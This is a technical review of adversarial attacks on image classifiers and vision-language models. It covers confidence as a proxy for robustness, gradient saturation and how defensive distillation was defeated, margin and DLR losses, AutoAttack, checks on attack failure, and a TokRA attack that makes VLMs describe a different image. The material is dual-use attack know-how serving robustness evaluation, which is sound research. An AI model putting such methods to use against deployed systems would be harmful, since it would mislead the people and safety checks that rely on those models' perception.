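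There are two thresholds because no single perturbation budget marks the limit of what people can see. For distances measured with PGD, they are 0.03 and 0.10, or about 8/255 and 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. "Robust" is a demanding label, since a sample that survives a perturbation of 8/255 but fails at 12/255 doesn't qualify.

The experiments used four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three of them (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet) were used to train the predictor, which took each model's internal vector for an image and estimated how likely the image was to be attackable or robust. The fourth, a wide ResNet, was the target, and the predictor had no access to it. The predictor was compared with the target's own confidence and the average confidence of the other three models.

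The measure of performance is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are correct with the share of the wanted samples that get flagged. The best possible score is 1. These are the scores when PGD measured the distances:

| Samples to find | Dataset | Target's confidence | Other models' confidence | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.797 |
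| | CIFAR-100 | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |
| Universally attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for the distance to the boundary. The table supports this less consistently than the conclusion suggests. The predictor is only slightly better than confidence at finding attackable samples. It is much better at finding robust samples on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 confidence is better at finding the target's robust samples. The results were similar when they measured distances with a simpler, single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the target's confidence scored 0.693 against the predictor's 0.683 for attackable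 samples, and 0.501 against 0.435 for robust ones. On CIFAR-100, the predictor scored higher, with 0.874 against 0.845 for attackable samples and 0.385 against 0.134 for robust ones. The predictor does best on universal robustness, which they designed it to predict.

The scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If 80% of the images are attackable, calling every image attackable scores 0.89, so a score near 0.9 may show little skill. A score of 0.008 for universally robust samples on CIFAR-10 implies that such samples are extremely rare, because flagging every image would score that much if about 0.4% of them were universally robust. The predictor scores 0.048, which is six times higher but still poor.

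If the target model's confidence measured an image's distance to that model's own decision boundary, it should identify attackable and robust samples better than the confidence of three other models does. On CIFAR-10 it does clearly worse, scoring 0.694 against 0.776 for attackable samples and 0.195 against 0.291 for robust ones. This result counts against the argument from confidence more than the table's headline comparison does. Much of what confidence measures may be how easy an image is for classifiers in general, which an average over three models would measure with less noise.

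The same images tended to be easy to attack whichever method was used. The distances from the single-step attack had Spearman rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with those from PGD and four other methods. (Spearman correlations run higher than Kendall's for the same data.) However, all the distances are upper bounds, and PGD ran for only eight steps, so a longer attack might have succeeded on a few of the "robust" samples.

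Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the test on text, using film reviews, tweets and four language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. A pixel budget doesn't apply to text, so they measured the size of a change by how much it changes the sentence's meaning, for example by the cosine distance between sentence vectors. They again found that uncertainty was not enough to identify attackable and robust samples. But the most vulnerable samples overlapped little between attack methods, and a predictor trained on one method failed on another. They attributed this to the methods' different definitions of an imperceptible change. For text, then, it may not make sense to ask whether confident predictions are harder to attack without naming the attack.

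### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested how far an attacker can move a vision-language model's confidence without changing its answer. They studied this because some systems accept an answer only if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise refer it to a person.

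The attack is a version of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and full access to the model. It lowers the model's confidence in right answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones. At every step, it checks that each token in the answer still has a margin of at least 1 over the next-highest-scoring token. Among the images that pass, it keeps the one that moves confidence furthest. The model then answers again from that image, and the new answer must match the original character for character. The researchers excluded the 41 of 12,000 samples that failed this last check.

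The experiment covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3) and three sets of questions about images, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each pairing of model and question set. It measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words, which is the sense used so far. Others included probes, small networks that estimate from the model's internal vectors whether the answer is right.

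Khanmohammadi and colleagues scored each confidence measure by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5. Before the attack, the median score of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. After an attack that used knowledge of which answers were right, the median was 0.09 or lower for every model and set of questions, so wrong answers almost always got higher confidence than right ones. An attacker who didn't know which answers were right, and just pushed high confidence down and low confidence up, still brought the two measures tested this way below 0.5.

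This result does not directly refute the idea that confident predictions are harder to attack, because the attacker was not allowed to change the answer. When the model becomes less confident on an image, the image may well have moved closer to the boundary, which would be consistent with that idea. The result does show that a model can give the same answer with very different confidence on two images within 8/255 of each other. If an image may already have been attacked, the model's confidence on it is poor evidence that it lies far from the boundary. Anyone using confidence to explain a failed attack has to measure it on the original image.

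In a further test, the attack also had to keep the probabilities of all possible next words close to their original values. On average, 62% of its effect on one of the probes remained. The probe's estimate moved a long way even though the model's word scores barely changed relative to one another, so that estimate can't be a reliable measure of the margin, let alone of the boundary distance.

The paper also has some evidence for the argument. In one set of experiments, a second vision-language model, the verifier, judged whether the first model's answer was correct, and an attacker tried to flip that judgement while seeing only the verifier's yes or no. About half of the samples flipped, and the verifier had been most certain about those that didn't. For the strongest pairing of model and verifier, the samples that didn't flip started at an average distance of 0.335 from the verifier's decision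 boundary, compared with 0.047 for those that did. The distance appears to be in units of the verifier's score, not pixels, so it is closer to a confidence than to ρ(x).

In this case, confidence on the original image predicted which attacks would fail, but the attacker was weak. An attack with full access to the verifier's gradients cut the average score for distinguishing right and wrong answers from 0.655 to 0.287, well below chance. The verifier's confidence therefore offered much less protection than the first attack suggested.

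In the same paper, only about 3% of the attack's steps left answers of about ninety tokens unchanged, even though the attack targeted the model's confidence and not its wording. An answer of that length almost always contains some word with an alternative that is nearly as probable, however confident the model is about the main point.

### What confidence predicts, and for which models

Confidence, or preferably the raw margin, is most useful for ranking images within a single adversarially trained classifier. It can also make it unnecessary to attack most of the images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images per model, chose the margin cutoff that best matched the results, and applied it to all 10,000 test images. This gave a close estimate of each model's accuracy under attack, except for the two models whose margins had tracked distance poorly. A sample of 500 would also have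 identified those two, because its images have measured distances to compare with their margins.

In ordinary classifiers and object detectors, confident predictions withstand attacks somewhat more often on average. The size of this effect varies so much between models and attacks that confidence can't establish why a particular attack failed. For CLIP, the evidence from Wang and colleagues concerns visible words, which affect the model through a different mechanism than faint noise does.

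For models that write answers, the verifier experiment supports the modest claim that a confident yes-or-no judgement resists an attacker with little access. It does not support treating high confidence as protection against an attacker who can compute gradients. Before attributing a failed attack on such a model to its confidence, one would want evidence that its margins track measured distances on at least a few hundred other images, with the same question format and the same rule for what counts as a wrong answer.

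## Did the sample resist, or was the attack too weak?

An attack can fail even when a perturbation within the budget would work, because it tries only a tiny fraction of the perturbations allowed. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), a widely used attack on a classifier of handwritten digits needed a perturbation with a median Euclidean length of 3.24 to change the answer, while a better attack needed only 1.15. With a limit of 2, the widely used attack would have failed on more than half of the images, even though the better one would have succeeded on more than half.

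An attack can fail to change a high-confidence prediction even when the decision boundary is close, because the gradient that guides the search may have nearly vanished.

### How confidence can stall an attack

The usual loss J for PGD is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Its gradient with respect to each answer's score is:

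$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer i, and the last term is 1 for the correct answer y and 0 for all others. For the bus with scores of 9, 6 and 5, the gradient is about −0.064 for "red", 0.047 for "orange" and 0.017 for "brown". The attack therefore pushes toward a lower score for "red" and higher scores for the other two, mainly "orange".

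With only two possible answers, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by a factor that depends on m:

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

The factor is the rival's probability, which shrinks from 0.047 at a margin of 3 to about 2 in a billion at a margin of 20. This shrinking is called saturation.

Very small gradients mostly don't affect PGD because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An entry of 0.05 and an entry of 0.000000001 both move a pixel value by one full step. In exact arithmetic, multiplying the gradient by a small positive factor would make no difference to PGD.

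Computers round these values, however. At a margin of 20, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the usual software computes a gradient of exactly zero for the correct answer's score. The gradient for the rival's score is tiny but not zero, so the attack is directed only at raising the rival's score, not at lowering the correct answer's. At a margin of a little over 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and PGD stops changing the input. In 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory, this happens at a margin of about 17.

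Rounding errors can also exceed a small gradient as it passes back through the layers. The gradient's signs then become partly random, and the attack starts to resemble random noise. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify underflow to zero and rounding as key reasons why PGD with cross-entropy makes models look more robust than they are.

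Methods that use the gradient's size have problems much earlier. Some of them minimise the size of the perturbation plus a weighted loss, and the same weight has to work throughout the search. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest successful perturbation, roughly half a million times larger. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

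### The case of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a training method that once seemed to make image classifiers almost immune to attack. The developer trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, T, before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer removes the division before using the second network.

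Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step.

Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had stalled. With T at 100, the second network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, and nothing scales them back down when the network is used. The absolute values of an image's scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the other classes usually rounded to zero, and so did the gradient. In a first reply, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The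 modified attack then made the network classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit chosen in advance.

Their longer paper replaced the loss with one that compares scores directly, and the new attacks succeeded on every image. Because the attacks had no limit on perturbation size, the sizes matter more than the success rate. With randomly chosen targets, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16 of the brightness range for the ordinary digit classifier and 0.18 for the distilled one. For small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), it rose from about 3/255 to 6/255 with distillation. Distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat for the photographs, but far less than the earlier success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

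Saturation didn't explain every failure. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores, and they couldn't explain why.

### Margin-based losses and AutoAttack

The untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss is the margin with its sign reversed, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$. It leaves out the softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink as confidence rises.

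The choice of loss matters little for most models. Yu and colleagues attacked 15 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. For 13 of them, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 1 to 3.5 percentage points above the lowest known figure. But one classifier kept 79% accuracy under cross-entropy and only 40% under the margin loss, so about half of its images that seemed to resist had survived because of the loss.

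A margin loss still grows when a model's scores are multiplied by a constant, so extreme scores can cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

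For the bus, this is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 5), or −0.75, and it doesn't change if every score is 100 times larger. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues later retested defensive distillation on 100 images in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). The distilled model's accuracy was 99% under an improved PGD attack with cross-entropy and 0% under the same attack with DLR.

The DLR loss needs at least three possible answers, so it is undefined when CLIP chooses between only "a red car" and "a blue car". It also works badly when the top three scores are nearly equal, because its denominator is then close to zero. Against one defence that produces such scores, Pintor and colleagues found 20% accuracy under attack with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. Running both losses is therefore safer than choosing one.

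Croce and Hein built their loss into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong answers in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest boundary using score differences, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect FAB. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradient and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

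Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Current practice for vision-language models

AutoAttack is still the usual benchmark for image classifiers. Yu and colleagues call it the de facto standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four of its attacks.

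Tests of vision-language models are less uniform and often less thorough. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* runs only the two PGD attacks, with cross-entropy and DLR losses, partly to save computation. It omits the gradient-free attack, which is best suited to exposing a gradient problem. Cross-entropy remains the standard loss in formal descriptions of attacks on CLIP, for example in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026).

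Some CLIP defences work while the model is in use, for instance by adding noise that counteracts the perturbation. *FPT-Noise* (2025) tests such a defence against ten-step PGD at 1/255, using an attacker who knows the model but not the defence, so the test is in effect a transfer attack on the defended system. *ATAC* (2025) also reports adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks on CLIP were significantly stronger in 32-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. Ordinary rounding may matter more here than full saturation, since a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits. Saturation is probably not the main cause because, with CLIP's multiplier of 100, a margin of 17 requires a similarity gap of 0.17, more than three times the gap in the red car example.

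*Robust CLIP* (2024) describes a more thorough procedure for models that write text. For captioning, it runs 100 steps of PGD in 16-bit arithmetic against each of the five reference captions and drops an image once its caption score is low enough. It then attacks the remaining images in 32-bit arithmetic, starting from the best perturbation found so far. For questions about images, it also runs targeted attacks that push the model towards answering "Maybe" or "Word".

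*Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes the most varied recent set of attacks. It covers PGD with cross-entropy loss, PGD with a margin loss, an attack that uses only the model's scores, one that uses only its answer, and a transfer attack. However, the test set has only 40 examples, so each example changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

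### Checks on a failed attack

The quickest check is to look at the gradient on the surviving image. If many gradient entries are exactly zero, the attack had little information about how to change the image, and a margin-based loss should replace the cross-entropy. If the attack succeeds with the new loss, the sample was never resistant. Zero gradients can occur even in models not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in classifiers trained on voting data, which often gave one of two answers with a confidence of exactly 1. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

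More steps help if the attack was still making progress when it stopped. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, one defence kept 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD but none under 100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) adds that hard images need more steps than easy ones, so a number that suits the average image may be too low for the images that survive.

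More steps don't help an attack that is stuck, so attackers also restart from random points within the perturbation budget. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered one model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%, but that test used a subset of 1,000 images, so part of the drop may be due to the choice of images.

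Checking every image along the attack's path, not just the last, can also reveal missed successes. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular software libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of one defence, this hid successful attacks on 33% of the samples.

Running the attack with a larger budget tests whether the search works at all. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a budget of half the brightness range is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. If the attack still fails on an image at that budget, its failure at 8/255 is not evidence that the image resists attack. The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget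 includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

Even attacks with no limit on perturbation size can fail on some well-regarded models. Pintor and colleagues ran such attacks on ten images for each of six robust classifiers, using improved PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the classifiers and on all ten for the sixth. Successful perturbations certainly existed for those images, so the search missed them. Ten images per classifier are too few to show how many perturbations the same search misses at 8/255.

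Trying several attacks guards against a weakness that all versions of one method share, but only if the attacks differ in kind. Yu and colleagues tested a classifier trained with the method of Ding and colleagues. The classifier's margins tracked boundary distance poorly. Its accuracy was 47 to 49% under PGD, whichever loss they used, but 40% under AutoAttack.

Attacks that don't use gradients are especially informative because they have less to work with than PGD and should do worse. If one of them flips an image that PGD couldn't, the likely cause is gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients don't help find perturbations that exist. Saturation, randomness inside the model and steps with no usable gradient are all forms of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at a major conference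 depended on gradient masking. They defeated six completely and one partially.

An image that survives all these attacks may still be vulnerable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the standard signs of masking don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't rule masking out.

Only a certified lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary can prove that a sample is resistant. Like the Lipschitz guarantee, the bounds available for large networks are usually too loose to cover a realistic perturbation budget. For most samples that survive attacks on a vision-language model, it is therefore unknown whether the sample resisted or the attack was too weak. Researchers can only report which attacks failed, at what budget, and with how many steps and restarts.

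## How does the limit on visibility cap the success rate?

At a budget of ε, an attack can succeed only on samples whose boundary distance is ε or less. The share of such samples is therefore the highest success rate that any attack can reach at that budget. If n is the number of samples that the model answers correctly before the attack, this ceiling is:

$$F(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of samples with } \rho(x) \leq \varepsilon}{n}$$

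F(ε), the cumulative distribution of the boundary distances, is the fraction of samples whose distance is at most the budget ε, so it never falls as the budget grows. Each successful attack shows that one sample's distance is at most ε, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on F(ε), the highest success rate possible at that budget.

Suppose ten photographs have boundary distances of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, 11 and 15 brightness levels. The table compares the ceiling on the success rate with the rate achieved by an imperfect attack, which always uses a perturbation twice as large as the smallest one that would work.

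| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 20% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Imperfect attack | 0% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The ceiling rises slowly from 4/255 to 8/255 because only one photograph has a distance in that range. The imperfect attack needs twice the limit to reach the same success rate. At 4/255 it fails on six photographs, but only three of them resist all perturbations of that size, so anyone judging by this attack alone would overestimate how many photographs resist.

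A targeted attack's ceiling can't be higher than an untargeted attack's, and is usually lower, because the nearest boundary may lead to an answer other than the target. A stricter rule for success also usually lowers the ceiling and can't raise it. A model therefore has a separate ceiling for each combination of goal and rule.

### A measured curve

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports success rates at five perturbation budgets on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. TokRA, the paper's white-box targeted attack, alters a source photograph so that the model describes a target photograph instead. The test used 469 source-target pairs from COCO, ranging from closely related subjects to unrelated ones.

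Qwen3-VL passes a photograph to its language model as four sequences of vectors. One enters at the input, and the model adds the other three in its early layers. Vector number i in each sequence always comes from the same part of the photograph. TokRA changes the source's pixels so that each vector points as nearly as possible in the direction of the target's vector for the same position, by minimising this loss:

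$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $f_s^{(i)}$ is vector i of sequence s, and N is the number of vectors in each sequence.

The researchers then asked the model four questions about each altered photograph, starting a new conversation for every question. The model had to name the main object, describe the picture in one sentence, say whether the target object was there, and say whether the source object was there. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers. An attack achieved complete replacement only if the model named the target, said the target was there and said the source was not, with all four answers in valid language. The content of the one-sentence description did not count, because the model is free to choose what to present as the main object when it describes a picture.

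Each of the remaining pairs ended in one of three states. In partial replacement, the model confirmed the target but failed to name it or failed to deny the source. In source retention, it didn't confirm the target. In degeneration, at least one answer wasn't valid language.

The researchers repeated the test at three of the budgets on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model with a different image encoder:

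| Budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%.

Making the target object appear in the model's answers takes a smaller perturbation budget than making the source object disappear. At a budget of 4/255, 42.4% of the pairs on Qwen3-VL were partial replacements, where the answers mentioned the target but still mentioned the source. The strict criterion counts these as failed attacks, although the model was already reporting an object that wasn't in the photograph. A criterion that required only the target to appear would count them as successes.

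The model also tended to combine the two photographs into one coherent scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one example at 4/255, the source showed a dog on sunlit stone steps, the target showed a tabby cat, and the model described the cat lying on the steps. This met the strict criterion for complete replacement, so even a full success can leave much of the original picture in the description.

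The attack needed a smaller perturbation on video than on photographs. At 1/255, it achieved complete replacement on 35.9% of 128 pairs of five-second clips, but on almost no photographs. The model confirmed the target in 70.3% of the video pairs. The number of frames doesn't seem to explain the difference, since attacks at 2/255 succeeded on 55 to 63% of pairs whether the model sampled 4 frames or 20. The clips and photographs came from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers stored the altered frames without compression and fed them straight to the model, so the result may not hold for videos uploaded to a website.

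GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human judgments. They report no curve for LLaVA-1.5 because TokRA did not converge on it within 500 steps, so the missing curve is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5 resists attack.

### When the ceiling belongs to the method

Earlier targeted attacks had little success at 4/255 or below, so vision-language models seemed resistant to perturbations of that size. Zhang and colleagues reran one older method, which raises the probability that the model answers a particular question with the target's name. Its rate of complete replacement stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. TokRA succeeded on 72% of the same pairs at 16/255, so the older method's low rate does not show that three quarters of the pairs can withstand a perturbation of that size.

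The older method often got the target into the answers, but its loss doesn't reward removing the source. With PA-Attack, which the researchers adapted to aim at a target photograph, the model denied the source in 31% of pairs at a budget of 16/255 but named the target in fewer than 1%. No pair reached complete replacement at any budget.

TokRA's own curve is also below the ceiling. In a side experiment at 4/255, aligning only the three additional sequences succeeded on 50.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for aligning all four. Aligning the vectors at a slightly earlier point in the network succeeded on 47.1%. The ceiling at 4/255 is therefore at least 50.1%, and higher if the other variants succeeded on any pairs that the best one missed. Zhang and colleagues also kept the last image of each run instead of the best one, so they may have missed some successes.

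Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, found a similar false ceiling. Their attacker alters a photograph so that an image generator working from its vector draws a tiger. An older method moves the photograph's vector towards the vector of the words "A huge tiger". Dou and colleagues first turn the words into a picture of a tiger, then move the photograph's vector towards that picture's vector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the older method succeeded 48% of the time with a limit of 4/255 and only 57% with a limit of 32/255. Between the same limits, the newer method's success rate rose from 76% to 99%.

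The older method's search seems to have worked as intended. Its alignment score, for which 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.72 to 0.96 between those two budgets. The photograph's vector ended up very close to the vector of the words, but matching the vectors was apparently a poor way to make the generator produce a tiger.

Curves also differ greatly between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* used 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and much larger budgets. An attack succeeded if a judge model classified the description as matching the target photograph.

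| Budget | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (13/255) | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 (26/255) | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 (51/255) | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but untargeted attacks at the same budgets changed its description of 93 to 97% of the photographs. So for nearly every photograph, attacks could reach the boundary with some other description, and the model was robust at most in the sense that the boundary with the target's description was far away.

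Even that is doubtful, because the curve is so flat. At 51/255, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to a fifth of the full range, enough to alter the picture greatly, yet success was no higher than at 13/255. Each attack ran for only 50 steps, and a larger budget can't help if the attack stops before using it. Granite-Vision's rate even fell slightly at the largest budget. Raising the budget can't lower the highest achievable success rate, though this drop is small enough to be variation between runs.

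Two attacks on Qwen2.5-VL allow a rough comparison. TokRA achieved complete replacement on 33% of pairs at 4/255, while the attack in the table reached 9.2% on a smaller version of the model, even with a higher limit of 13/255 and a looser rule for success. The photographs also differ, but the gap is hard to explain unless the second attack was much weaker.

In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026) compared a tight limit with no limit. Their attack tries to confuse a model by raising the entropy of its next-word probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. They divided the entropy on the attacked image by the entropy on the original or on a randomly noisy copy, whichever was higher. With full access to four open models, the best setting gave an average ratio of 2.3 under a limit of 0.01 (less than 3/255) and 5.1 without a limit.

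These ratios can't be converted into success rates, so they can't be plotted on the same curve as TokRA's. They do show that a tight limit can weaken an attack considerably without stopping it. The figure for the attack with no limit also describes a different situation, because the attacker can turn the picture (here a screenshot of a news site) into noise.

### Does the budget measure visibility?

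F(ε) is the ceiling under a limit on how much pixel values change, but the attacker's real constraint is what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation of a photograph, even though it changes many pixel values by a large amount. Removing a few important edges, by contrast, can be obvious even when it is a small change by some pixel measures. Earlier work had shown that images can look alike despite large pixel differences. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested human perception directly in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* and added that small pixel differences don't always go unnoticed.

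The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is an older alternative that takes some account of the picture. It compares two images x and y as follows:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The means μ measure brightness, the standard deviations σ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how much structure the images share. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually applies the formula to small regions and averages the results.

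Here are the scores for three changes to a region with an average brightness of 120, using the usual constants. Each change moves every pixel value by exactly eight levels.

| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brighten the whole region | 0.998 |
| Add random noise to a busy region (standard deviation of 40) | 0.98 |
| Add random noise to a smooth region (standard deviation of 5) | 0.63 |

All three changes use the full budget of 8/255 and have the same Euclidean length. But noise is much easier to see on a clear sky than on foliage, and SSIM reflects this.

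LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations. The activations are weighted to fit people's choices about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. LPIPS matches such choices more often than SSIM does.

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it can also be attacked. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports perturbations within a budget of 0.05 that produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible perturbations that reverse which of two images the metric scores as closer to a reference, while people's choice between the two stays the same.

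An attack on a classifier can distort LPIPS scores even if it wasn't designed to. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, compared images carrying perturbations computed for them with images carrying perturbations computed for other images. The two kinds looked similar, but LPIPS gave the first kind higher distances when it used the same type of network as the classifier. With two other networks, PGD perturbations caused little distortion, but those from another family of attacks still distorted the scores. The article concludes that researchers still need to survey people.

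*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel distances to define a small change, half of them only because other papers did. Based on its own tests with people, which focused on small changes, it cautions against using pixel distances, SSIM or deep-network representations for this purpose. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also found that pixel distances don't correlate with human judgement. They published a database of human ratings and used it to test fifteen possible replacements. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a more direct approach, in which a person's judgements guide the search for a perturbation.

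A more recent survey shows how much visibility can vary at a single budget. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, showed 127 people original and attacked images, one at a time, and asked how altered each one looked. All four attacks had a budget of 0.05 and tried to make an ordinary image classifier label cats as dogs by querying it, without access to its gradients.

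The researchers also trained software to detect attacked images, and tested whether the attacks survived JPEG compression. Both tests used a budget of 0.1. The detection score is the chance that the software ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attack survived if compression lowered the model's confidence in the wrong label by less than 0.05.

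| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly altered | Detection score | Survived compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 0.73 | 1.3% |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 0.50 | 18.7% |
| SimBA | 27% | 0.63 | 2.0% |
| Square Attack | 9% | 0.96 | 15.3% |

The same limit on pixel values allowed one attack that people mostly overlooked and another that they nearly always noticed. Attacks that were harder for people to see also weren't always harder for software to detect or more likely to survive compression. SimBA-DCT was the hardest for people to see, but software could partly detect it, and compression nearly always weakened it. ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, evaded the software completely and survived compression most often, but was easier to see than SimBA-DCT.

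The limit on visibility caps the success rate partly because making a perturbation more robust can also make it easier to see. ECLIPSE smooths its perturbation, and the coarser pattern survives JPEG compression more often. Without the smoothing, the survival rate fell from 18.7% to 0.7%. But more than half of the people who compared the two versions found the smoothed one more visible.

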